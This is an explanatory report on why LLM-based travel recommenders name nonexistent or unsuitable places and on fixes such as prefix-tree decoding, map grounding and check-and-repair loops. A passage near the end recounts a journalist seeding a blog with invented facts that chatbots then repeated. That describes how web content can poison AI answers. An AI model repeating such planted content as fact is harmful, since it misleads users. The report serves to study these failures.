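The list did not lead the models to consider all the venues on it. On average, a model never recommended 41.5% of them to any of the 320 user profiles. Each model made 3,200 choices per neighborhood, so random picking would have left practically no venue out. Moreover, the models mostly ignored the same venues: 18.8% got no recommendation from any of the five, compared with the 2.0% that Chen and colleagues would expect if the models ignored venues independently. (The two averages don't quite fit together. If the models ignored 41.5%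 on average, independence would give at most 0.415⁵, or 1.2%. The published 2.0% implies an average of about 46%. The excess is large either way.)

Some agreement is expected, because a random sample of food venues includes places that suit hardly anyone's request, and five restaurant critics would probably skip many of the same ones. But the models' agreement doesn't seem to be based on quality. The number of Yelp reviews predicted whether a venue got any recommendation about 14 times as strongly as its Yelp rating did.

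Chen and colleagues conclude that the models pay selective attention to venues even when they have the information they need. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because the prompt gave only each venue's name and address. A model had to guess the cuisine, price and rating from the name or rely on its training, which would have taught it more about venues with many reviews. Adding a line of description to each venue, as ITINERA does, would show how much of the neglect comes from missing knowledge.

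The order of the list may also have contributed. Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, found that the order of candidates in a prompt can strongly affect what a model recommends. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models' choices shift toward the start of the list as it gets longer, even when the right answers are spread evenly. Chen and colleagues drew each list with a fixed random seed and don't describe reshuffling it between prompts. If all five models read the venues in the same order, they could have neglected the same ones near the end. This could account for part of the 18.8%, but not for the link with Yelp reviews, since a random order is unrelated to them. Shuffling the list for every user would test this, and would also be a simple remedy in a real product. Bito and colleagues propose another remedy, in which the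 model builds its ranking through repeated selections, and report that it makes the model less sensitive to order.

A fixed list also doesn't ensure that similar users get similar advice. Given the same 100 venues, the model recommended places to the highest-income profiles where customers spend more than twice as much per transaction as at the places it recommended to the lowest-income profiles. When the prompt gave every profile the same budget, a gap of $13.30 remained.

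### Blocking identifiers that don't exist

Constrained decoding prevents the model from choosing anything outside the database, and it works with millions of places because the list doesn't have to fit into the prompt. Before the model writes each token, a program sets the probability of any token that wouldn't continue a permitted sequence to zero. It finds these tokens using a prefix tree, which stores all permitted sequences and merges their shared beginnings.

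Suppose a database has four places, and each has an identifier made up of a district, a category and a number.

| Place | Identifier |
|---|---|
| Café Élan | Chiado, café, 1 |
| Marigold Bistro | Chiado, restaurant, 1 |
| Silver Lantern | Chiado, restaurant, 2 |
| Porta Azul | Belém, restaurant, 1 |

The tree then permits the following tokens.

| Tokens so far | Permitted next |
|---|---|
| None | Chiado, Belém |
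| Chiado | café, restaurant |
| Chiado, café | 1 |
| Chiado, restaurant | 1, 2 |
| Belém | restaurant |
| Belém, restaurant | 1 |

If a user asks for a café in Belém, a model without the tree might produce "Belém, café, 1", which belongs to no place. With the tree, the model can only follow "Belém" with "restaurant, 1", so the user gets Porta Azul, which is real but not a café.

Whether this happens depends on how the program scores the sequences. Suppose the model gives "Belém" a probability of 0.7 and "Chiado" 0.2. After either district, it gives "café" 0.9 and "restaurant" 0.05, and at the end it gives the number 1 a probability of 0.8. The remaining probability goes to tokens outside the tree. The method in *Vectorizing the Trie* (Su, Katsman and colleagues, 2026) blocks those tokens but leaves the other probabilities unchanged. Porta Azul then scores 0.7 · 0.05 · 0.8 = 0.028 and Café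 Élan 0.2 · 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.144, so the café in the neighboring district wins. Other systems rescale the probabilities of the permitted tokens at each step to add up to 1. "Restaurant" is the only permitted token after "Belém", so its probability rises from 0.05 to 1, which hides how poorly it fits the request. Porta Azul then wins by 0.78 to 0.21.

The program can choose Café Élan only if it keeps more than one unfinished sequence, a method called beam search. If it committed to the most probable token at each step, it would choose "Belém" and then be unable to return a café.

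### GenPOI and the ten million places of Tencent Maps

*Revisiting General Map Search via Generative Point-of-Interest Retrieval* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied the technique to places in China. Its system, GenPOI, answers vague searches such as "nearby park for a romantic date". Each place's identifier starts with six tokens for its location. These come from a geohash, a code in which each additional character narrows the area, and six characters locate a place to within about 600 meters. Three more tokens, each with 128 possible values, summarize the place's name and category and also reflect its location. If two places have the same code, an extra token tells them apart.

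At each step, GenPOI gives a permitted token v the probability

P(v) = exp(s(v)/τ) / Σ exp(s(w)/τ)

where s is the model's raw score, τ sets the amount of randomness, and the sum runs over all permitted tokens w. All other tokens get zero. This is the rescaling described above.

There are 32⁶ · 128³ possible codes, or about 2.3 quadrillion, and the nationwide database has 11.6 million places. A code written at random would therefore match a place only about once in 190 million tries. Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models on user searches and measured the share of invalid codes with and without the tree.

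| Results per search | Five cities, no tree | Nationwide, no tree | Both, with tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52.3% | 64.9% | 0% |
| 10 | 64.6% | 74.8% | 0% |
| 20 | 78.5% | 83.5% | 0% |

Longer result lists have more invalid codes because the model has to go further down its own ranking. These rates are a poor guide to how often a chatbot invents restaurants, because the model here had to produce nine or more tokens of an artificial code, and a user would never see an invalid code as a plausible name.

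The zeros follow from the design and don't show that the results are good. For nationwide searches, the better of the two models included the place the user finally clicked on in its 20 results 68.6% of the time. In the other 31.4%, it returned 20 existing places but missed that one. Some of those 20 may have suited the user just as well, since many parks are good for a date, so the miss rate overstates the errors.

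Without a further safeguard, 4.8% of this model's results were more than ten times as far from the user as the place they clicked. GenPOI therefore estimates how local a search is, because someone looking for a toilet wants one within a few hundred meters, while an airport can be much farther away. It then fixes the first location tokens to match the user's position. These steps reduced the distant results to 0.6%.

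*Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) shows, on tasks unrelated to maps, that a valid answer can still be wrong. A prefix tree limited every answer to the permitted labels, but a small Qwen model classifying questions from bank customers chose the right label only 24.8% of the time. Still, blocking invalid labels gave the highest accuracy in 21 of 24 combinations of model and task.

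A simpler alternative is to let the model write freely and discard invalid codes afterwards. *Guess Where You Go* (Zhai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system on the homepage of the Amap app that predicts a user's next destination as a short code and finds the place in a lookup table. The app has no place to display for a code that isn't in the table, so invented codes can't reach the user. The drawback is that discarding codes can leave few results. If 83.5% of codes were invalid, as with GenPOI, a search for 20 places would yield about three valid ones. Even a valid place is often the wrong one. On Amap's own data, the version in the app predicted the next destination correctly 28.2% of the time, compared with 26.8% for the system it replaced. Clicks per view still rose by 5.8%.

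### When the model also writes sentences

GenPOI returns only places, but an assistant has to combine them with ordinary text. In *Eliminating Out-of-Domain Recommendations in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write a marker before and after each recommended item. Between the markers, the program permits only items in the catalog. Two versions used a prefix tree, one with short titles and one with codes, and a third retrieved the item whose embedding was closest to the model's internal state. In tests with video games, films and toys, none of the top ten recommendations fell outside the catalog.

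Outside the markers, the model can write anything. It could recommend Porta Azul in the protected part and then add that the Golden Lantern next door, which doesn't exist, is even better. A developer who wants a guarantee for the whole answer also has to check the surrounding text for place names.

The tree doesn't control the number of recommendations either, or prevent repeats, so a list of ten could contain Café Élan three times. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026), which uses the same markers, therefore measures separately whether the model returns the requested number of items and whether it repeats any. For places, codes are also safer than titles, because all the branches of a chain may have the same title.

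### Leaving the choice to ordinary software

In ITINERA and GenPOI, the model still chooses the places. In CRAFT, a route planner by Elmahallawy and Eldawy, the model only describes what the user wants. In their example, the driver of an electric car with a 10% charge wants to stop at a park with a playground and then at a Thai restaurant. The prompt contains the database's categories and attributes, which the model uses to turn "a Thai restaurant" into the category "restaurant" with the cuisine "thai". The model also extracts the start, the destination, the order of the stops and any limits. Ordinary software finds the start and destination on the road network and converts the units. If the car's full range is 100 miles, the 10% charge becomes a range of 16,093 meters.

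Next, the model writes four short functions for a search program that stays the same for every request. The first sets the starting values, which are 16,093 meters of charge and no stops visited. The second updates these values for each stretch of road. It subtracts the road's length from the charge, refills the battery at charging stations, counts suitable stops, and rejects any road that would leave the battery empty. The third decides when the search can drop a partial route because another has reached the same junction with at least as much charge, at least as many stops and no more distance. The fourth recognizes a complete route. The search program explores the real road network and returns the shortest route that qualifies. In this example, that route includes a charging station the driver didn't mention.

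Elmahallawy and Eldawy tested CRAFT on 1,000 requests against a baseline model working alone, which had at least 30% of its stops fail. They also tested LLMAP, an earlier system in which a model extracts the types of stops and software picks real places.

| Model | Correct, model alone | Correct, LLMAP | Correct, CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 200 | 420 | 911 |
| GPT-4.1 | 265 | 421 | 934 |
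| gpt-oss-20b | 200 | 408 | 824 |

Invented stops explain only part of the gap. GPT-4.1 alone failed on 542 requests mainly because of invented businesses or addresses, and on another 193 because its route broke a condition, such as the limit on distance between stops. Even if using real stops had fixed all 542 failures, it would have got 807 requests right, well below CRAFT's 934. LLMAP's results support this, since it uses only real stops and still failed on more than half of the requests, though it wasn't built for electric cars or distance limits. On 1,000 requests modeled on LLMAP's own benchmark, LLMAP did as well as CRAFT with two of the three models, although CRAFT usually found shorter routes.

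CRAFT's design guarantees that every stop is in the database and that the roads between stops connect, but not that the model translates the request correctly. GPT-4.1 translated 93.5% of requests without error, and a mistake such as the wrong category would send the driver to a real place of the wrong kind. The generated code can also contain errors. For example, a faulty rule for dropping partial routes could discard the best one without warning. With GPT-4.1, CRAFT returned 15 routes that broke a condition and 26 times failed to find a route that existed.

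Vague requests are harder to handle because the database has no column for some things people want, such as playgrounds. For these, CRAFT compares the request with written descriptions of places, and a model decides whether they match. Only 87,316 of the 627,220 places in Southern California have a description, and a model wrote some of these from the place's attributes. On 200 requests involving attributes or descriptions, CRAFT with GPT-4.1 was right 134 times and wrongly reported that no route existed 51 times.

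But a database query is the most likely of these designs to return nothing when nothing fits, which is an advantage. Fifty of the 1,000 requests had no solution. CRAFT with GPT-4.1 recognized 48 of them, while GPT-4.1 alone recognized one. A prefix tree always leads to some place unless the developer adds a "none" option, and the prompt in the US audit required ten choices whatever the list contained.

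### Closed places and missing ones

A database may still list a place after it has closed, and none of these methods detects this. If 5% of the restaurants in a candidate list have closed and the model picks ten without regard to this, the chance of at least one closed restaurant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A check against the same database would still report a fail rate of zero. Elmahallawy and Eldawy's figures have this limitation too, because their checking program replays each route on the same map that CRAFT used to plan it. A fair test of any grounded system needs a second source, such as a different map service or a phone call.

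Developers can remove places they know have closed. Su and colleagues built their tree for YouTube, where it restricts recommendations to 20 million recent videos and adds only 0.25% to the model's running time. A map service could rebuild its tree every night without the closed cafés, as long as the status field is right. New places are just as easy to add. Chen, Zheng and colleagues give each one a code and insert it without retraining the model.

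Places missing from the database are harder to notice, because users never learn which café the system couldn't offer. Tests rarely reveal them either. Elmahallawy and Eldawy wrote their requests so that every required stop was at a location in their database, which meant a gap in the data could not make CRAFT fail. But 5–10% of the stops that models named from memory in the same region were real places missing from that database.

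Some databases leave places out deliberately. Chen, Zheng and colleagues kept only the most-clicked places on Tencent Maps for GenPOI, and ITINERA's shared database comes from trending social media posts. A new café that nobody has posted about or clicked on would be missing from both, even if it was exactly what the user asked for.

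## Looking places up during or after writing

A candidate list has to be ready before the model starts writing. Other systems look places up while the model writes, or check the finished draft.

| Method | Sequence | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | The model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and the model answers from them | The model skips the search, relies on a false or outdated page, or adds names from memory |
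| Map call | The model sends a query to a map service, receives place records, and answers from them | The model skips the call, picks the wrong record, or adds details that the record lacks |
| Draft check | The model writes an answer, a program looks up each name, and the program or the model revises the answer | The extractor misses a name, the matcher makes an error, or the revision changes what the user asked for |

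Only the draft check examines the names in the answer. A web search or a map call gives the model information about real places, but the model can still add places that weren't in the results.

### GPT-6 Luna with web search

Chen and colleagues repeated their US restaurant audit with a version of GPT-6 Luna that could search the web. The share of unmatched names fell significantly in only two of the five cities. Neighborhoods' rates with and without search had a correlation of 0.88, so their ranking changed little. Search did not widen the range of recommendations either. Without search, the model left an average of 91.1% of local restaurants unmentioned, and with search this share was significantly larger in three cities.

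This is weaker evidence against web search than it seems. The significance tests compared neighborhoods within each city, so the same fall could be significant in Houston, which has 88 neighborhoods, but not in Boston, which has 26. The paper also shows the rates as box plots without stating the averages, so the size of the change is unclear.

Counting unique names could also hide an improvement. Suppose that, without search, all the answers about one neighborhood contain 100 different names, and 24 have no match. With search, they contain 75 different names, and 18 have no match. The number of unmatched names has fallen by a quarter, but the fail rate is 24% both times. Something like this may have happened in the three cities where the model recommended a narrower range of restaurants.

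Missed matches could hide an even larger improvement, because web search can lead a model to new or obscure restaurants that the database lacks. Without search, GPT-6 Luna's fail rate was 24.3%. If the check missed 15% of the real restaurants the model named from memory, and never accepted an invented one, about 11% of the names were inventions. If search eliminated every invention but led the model to newer and more obscure restaurants, of which the check missed 20%, the fail rate would fall by only 4.3 points, to 20%.

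The correlation of 0.88 also has two possible explanations. Search may have done little to prevent invention, so the same neighborhoods still had the most invented names. Or many of the unmatched names in both versions may belong to real restaurants that are missing from the database or more than 5 km away, which web search would not fix. In that case, invention also explains less of the neighborhood pattern in the closed-book answers than it seems to.

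### What Google Maps returns to Gemini

With a map call, the model works from place records instead of web pages. Google sells developers such a service, called Grounding with Google Maps, which they can switch on for its Gemini models. According to Google's manual, the model detects when a question is about places and sends a text query to Google Maps, along with the user's coordinates if the developer has supplied them. The coordinates matter for a query such as "coffee shops near me" but have little effect on one about a specific place. The service retrieves data such as addresses, opening hours, photos and reviews, which the model uses to write its answer.

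The answer comes with a list of sources, each with a title, a link and a place ID. A second list matches passages of the answer, identified by their start and end positions, to these sources. Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Maps in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that the link may lead to the place's page on Google Maps or to a review. Firebase's *GoogleMapsGroundingChunk interface*, a reference page for app developers, also lists a field for the text of the "place answer", which a program could compare with the model's wording.

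The list of passages may not cover the whole answer. In a sample from Google Cloud, the model describes a restaurant in Alexandria, Virginia, called The Italian Place. The first sentence, which says it is good for children and offers takeout, has an entry that points to the restaurant's record. The second gives a rating of 4.2 stars from 411 reviews and has no entry. The rating may well come from Google Maps too, but a program can't confirm this from the list.

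Even when a sentence has a source, a program should compare the place name in the sentence with the source's title before treating the place as confirmed. In the sample answer in Google's manual, a sentence about a restaurant called CanteenM links to a source titled "Heaven on 7th Marketplace". CanteenM could be inside the marketplace, or someone may have edited the sample by hand, so this example isn't evidence that such mismatches are common.

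A program can use the place ID for further checks. A tutorial from Firebase (2026), Google's platform for app developers, uses it to fetch the exact coordinates, and a program could fetch the business status the same way. The manual for Google's newest interface lists only a name and a link for each citation. According to the manual, the service also supports only English prompts and answers, a serious restriction for a travel assistant. For Gemini 3 and later models, each search after the first 5,000 in a month costs 1.4 cents, so a plan that takes ten searches then costs about 14 cents.

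### Tests of planners with search or maps

No independent test appears to have measured how often answers that use Grounding with Google Maps include invented or closed places. Google says that in its own internal tests, combining it with web search gave significantly better answers than using either alone, according to The Decoder's *google brings live google maps data to its gemini models*.

The closest comparison is *When AI Tells the Truth?*, a 2025 preprint that tested three kinds of trip planner in 371 scenarios that varied in location, trip length and mode of transport. One used only a language model, one added web search, and one had map data. The abstract reports that grounding, especially through Google Maps, "virtually eliminates hallucinations" and unrealistic timing. It doesn't give rates or define a hallucination, so the finding can't be compared with a fail rate. If the researchers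 also used Google Maps to check the places, the design itself would produce a result close to zero. The best planner used Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, a model from 2024.

A model with a map tool doesn't always use it. In an example from *LiveGeo* (2026), a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to choose a venue for a meeting of four people and listed the candidates. The model chose one of them, Cabo Beach, without looking anything up, and submitted it with a latitude and longitude of zero, a point in the Atlantic off West Africa. The answer would have passed a check of the name alone.

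Models that search get more facts right, but their plans may suit the user less well. *VeriTrip* (2026) tested planners that had to find their information on ordinary web pages. The planner that scored highest for factual grounding, at 68.6%, searched extensively. When requests were more complex, the planners looked up more evidence and got more facts right, but their plans met fewer of the user's overall conditions. One measure of how well the plans met these conditions fell by 21% for GPT-4o mini and 28% for o3. *VeriTrip* attributes this to planners confirming individual facts about a place without checking that it matched what the user wanted.

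### A check-and-repair loop

A check on the finished draft doesn't depend on the model's decision to search. *Optimizing LLM-based trip planning* (Zhai and Awasthi, 2025) describes one that Google built for the trip ideas in its search engine. Gemini drafts a list of activities and notes how important each one is to the request. A program then adds current opening hours and travel times, and retrieves other activities as possible substitutes. For each day, it scores different sets of activities by whether they fit the opening hours and travel times and how closely they resemble the draft, which favors small changes. It then exchanges activities between days as long as this raises the total score.

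A general version of the loop, which also handles invented places, could work as follows.

1. Extract each place from the draft, together with its purpose, such as "vegetarian lunch". Mark the places that the user asked for by name.
2. Look up each place in the right city. If the map service returns an error, try again instead of treating the place as missing.
3. Accept the place if one record clearly matches it, the record shows it open at the planned time, and nothing in the record conflicts with the request.
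4. Flag the place for the user if the match is uncertain, or if there is a problem with a place the user asked for by name.
5. Replace any other failed place if a search finds one that serves the same purpose, and tell the user.
6. Drop the place if nothing suitable turns up, and tell the user.
7. Rewrite the text about any changed stops and check the new version. After two rounds, flag whatever remains unresolved.

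The program treats places the user named differently from other places because travelers do too. For *AlterAtlas*, Huang, Du and Zhang (2026) interviewed seven people who plan trips at least once a month. All seven started with a few fixed points, such as a major sight or a reservation, and considered a plan successful if it got them to all of these. They saw the stops in between as largely interchangeable. The researchers also concluded that users should know exactly what has changed in a revised plan. The sample is small and limited to people aged 23 to 31, but it seems safe to assume that someone who asked for a particular restaurant doesn't want it replaced without notice.

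Ho and Ho, in *AI-Driven Intelligent Itinerary Generation*, propose a similar loop where the model revises any part of the plan that fails a check against Google Maps. If a name such as "Central Park" is ambiguous, their program chooses the most similar name that fits the city, which can accept an uncertain match without the user's knowledge. They also point out that errors can build up over successive rounds and that each round takes more calls to the map service. The paper is conceptual and has no measurements.

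### One itinerary through the loop

Suppose a user asks for a relaxed Monday in Lisbon with a small museum, a vegetarian lunch and dinner at Porta Azul. The places and records in this example are made up.

| Stop in the draft | Result of the lookup | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Breakfast at Cafe Elan | Café Élan, open | Accept and correct the spelling |
| Little Tile House, a small museum | No match; the most similar name is Grand Tile House, the largest museum in the city | Replace with the small Clock Museum and tell the user |
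| Vegetarian lunch at the Golden Lantern | No match; the most similar name is the Silver Lantern, a steakhouse | Replace with Green Table, a vegetarian restaurant nearby, and tell the user |
| Coffee at Harbor Beans | Permanently closed | Drop and tell the user |
| Dinner at Porta Azul | Matches, but closed on Mondays | Flag and ask whether to change the day or the restaurant |

Two of the five names in the draft have no match, so its fail rate is 40%. Harbor Beans and Porta Azul have records and don't count as failures, but either one would have spoiled part of the day.

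In the second round, the program looks up the Clock Museum and Green Table and finds both. It also has to check the distances again, since a suitable replacement could be on the other side of the city. Models are poor at keeping places close together on their own. Shen and colleagues found that the places in their generated plans were more than 17 kilometers apart on average, compared with 7.3 kilometers in real travelers' plans.

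### Replacing a stop without telling the user

A simpler program would replace each unmatched name with the most similar record without mentioning the change. It would send a vegetarian user who wanted a small museum to Grand Tile House, the largest museum in the city, and to the Silver Lantern, a steakhouse. Both places exist, so the fail rate would drop from 40% to zero. The careful loop would also reach zero, so comparing final fail rates wouldn't show which program had met the request.

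Choosing substitutes by popularity can have the same effect. Zhai and Awasthi describe a user who wants a weekend in New York with lots of lesser-known museums and no large crowds. When they built the plan only from search results, without Gemini's draft, it included the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Guggenheim. With the draft, it contained only lesser-known museums, such as the New York Transit Museum. Their system takes substitutes from the same search, so a repair step that ignored the request could replace an invented small museum with the Metropolitan.

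Anyone testing a repair system should therefore report the fail rate before and after the repair, how many places the program replaced, dropped or flagged, and how many of the user's conditions the final plan meets.

Dropping every unmatched name would avoid bad substitutes, but it would also remove many real places. In the earlier example, where the check finds 85% of real places, 141 real places would be dropped along with 59 invented ones. The losses would be greatest where the map is least complete, so the assistant would recommend even fewer places in neighborhoods it already covers poorly. Trying another spelling or a second database before dropping a name would keep some of the real places.

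Allowing more replacement attempts also raises the chance that an invented place passes the check. Suppose a village has no vegetarian restaurant, so the model invents one for each suggestion, and the check wrongly accepts 5% of inventions. After ten suggestions, the chance that at least one has passed is about 40%. Limiting the model to two suggestions reduces that chance to about 10%.

Developers can also use the results of such checks for training. In *SMAP*, one model drafts a route and a second corrects it using map data. The drafting model then trains on the corrected routes as good examples and the faulty drafts as bad ones. The abstract reports significantly fewer geographical hallucinations. But a similar system that treated failed matches as errors would make the model less likely to suggest real places that the map lacks.

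### Why a source is not proof

Grounded answers often include links, which can make them look more reliable than they are. In 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post containing invented facts, and ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI Overviews in Google Search soon repeated them as true. This account comes from the OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog*, an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, but Germain also discusses the experiment in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*. The experiment began with a tip that publishing an article on your own website can be enough to manipulate the answers other people get from these tools.

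An invented café would probably be just as easy to spread. Little has been written about most new cafés, so a search might find only a single post and nothing to contradict it. In the Weldborough case, a false article appeared without any intention to deceive. Checking a map would help because it is a separate source, unless whoever invented the café had also created a listing for it.

A real source may still not support the sentence next to it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *TRACE*, using 34,208 Yelp reviews of 2,400 restaurants, hotels and attractions in eight US cities. They generated 10,000 conversations in which a traveler asks for recommendations, and tested 14 systems on them, some using language models and others using only conventional search and ranking.

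One score measures how closely the quotes in an answer match the reviews they cite. It was between 0.98 and 0.999 for every system in the main comparison, so false quotations were rare. Another score uses a small language model to judge whether the cited review supports the recommendation. On this score, the conventional systems got only 0.11 to 0.19, and those with language models got 0.03 to 0.05. For example, a system might accurately quote a review that praises a restaurant's patio but recommend the restaurant as quiet, cheap and good for children.

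The scores can be low even when the recommendations are sound, because a review can't directly support a sentence such as "this would suit your group", and the small model may miss support that a person would recognize. Agreement among five people who assessed the citations in 90 answers was also low, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Still, their ratings of citation quality had a correlation of 0.80 with the score for matching quotes, so accurate quotation is a useful signal, though not proof.

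Zhao and colleagues also combine several measures into one grounding score:

CGS = GS · min(1, CD/0.05) · (0.5 + 0.5 · PC)

GS is the score for matching quotes, CD measures how densely the answer quotes the reviews, and PC is the share of features mentioned in the answer, such as price or atmosphere, that have a citation nearby. CD keeps a system from scoring well by citing almost nothing. For a language model without special instructions to quote, the formula gives 0.981 · 1 · (0.5 + 0.5 · 0.297), or about 0.64. None of the three terms measures whether the review supports the claim, so a system that placed an accurate but irrelevant quote beside every feature would score close to 1.

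Requiring more quotes may also worsen recommendations. The language model chose the right place out of eight candidates 53.3% of the time without this requirement, and 38.1% of the time in a version that had to include longer quotes. The version with longer quotes also retrieved its evidence differently, so the requirement may not account for the whole gap.

*MAP* (2026) tested assistants, some with web search, on questions about accessibility. It uses the label "Useful but Potentially Unsafe" for answers that make at least one claim contradicted by the benchmark's data. To get this label, an answer must also recommend at least one place in the data and include some accessibility information that is supported or unverified. Other answers were too vague, such as those that called a place wheelchair-accessible when the question was about its main entrance.

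Some of these details have their own fields in the place record. Google Cloud lists opening hours, vegetarian food and wheelchair access among the properties its service can use. A program can copy such a field into the answer instead of having the model infer the detail from a review. The field may still be wrong or out of date, so it is safer for a wheelchair user to call the restaurant before going.
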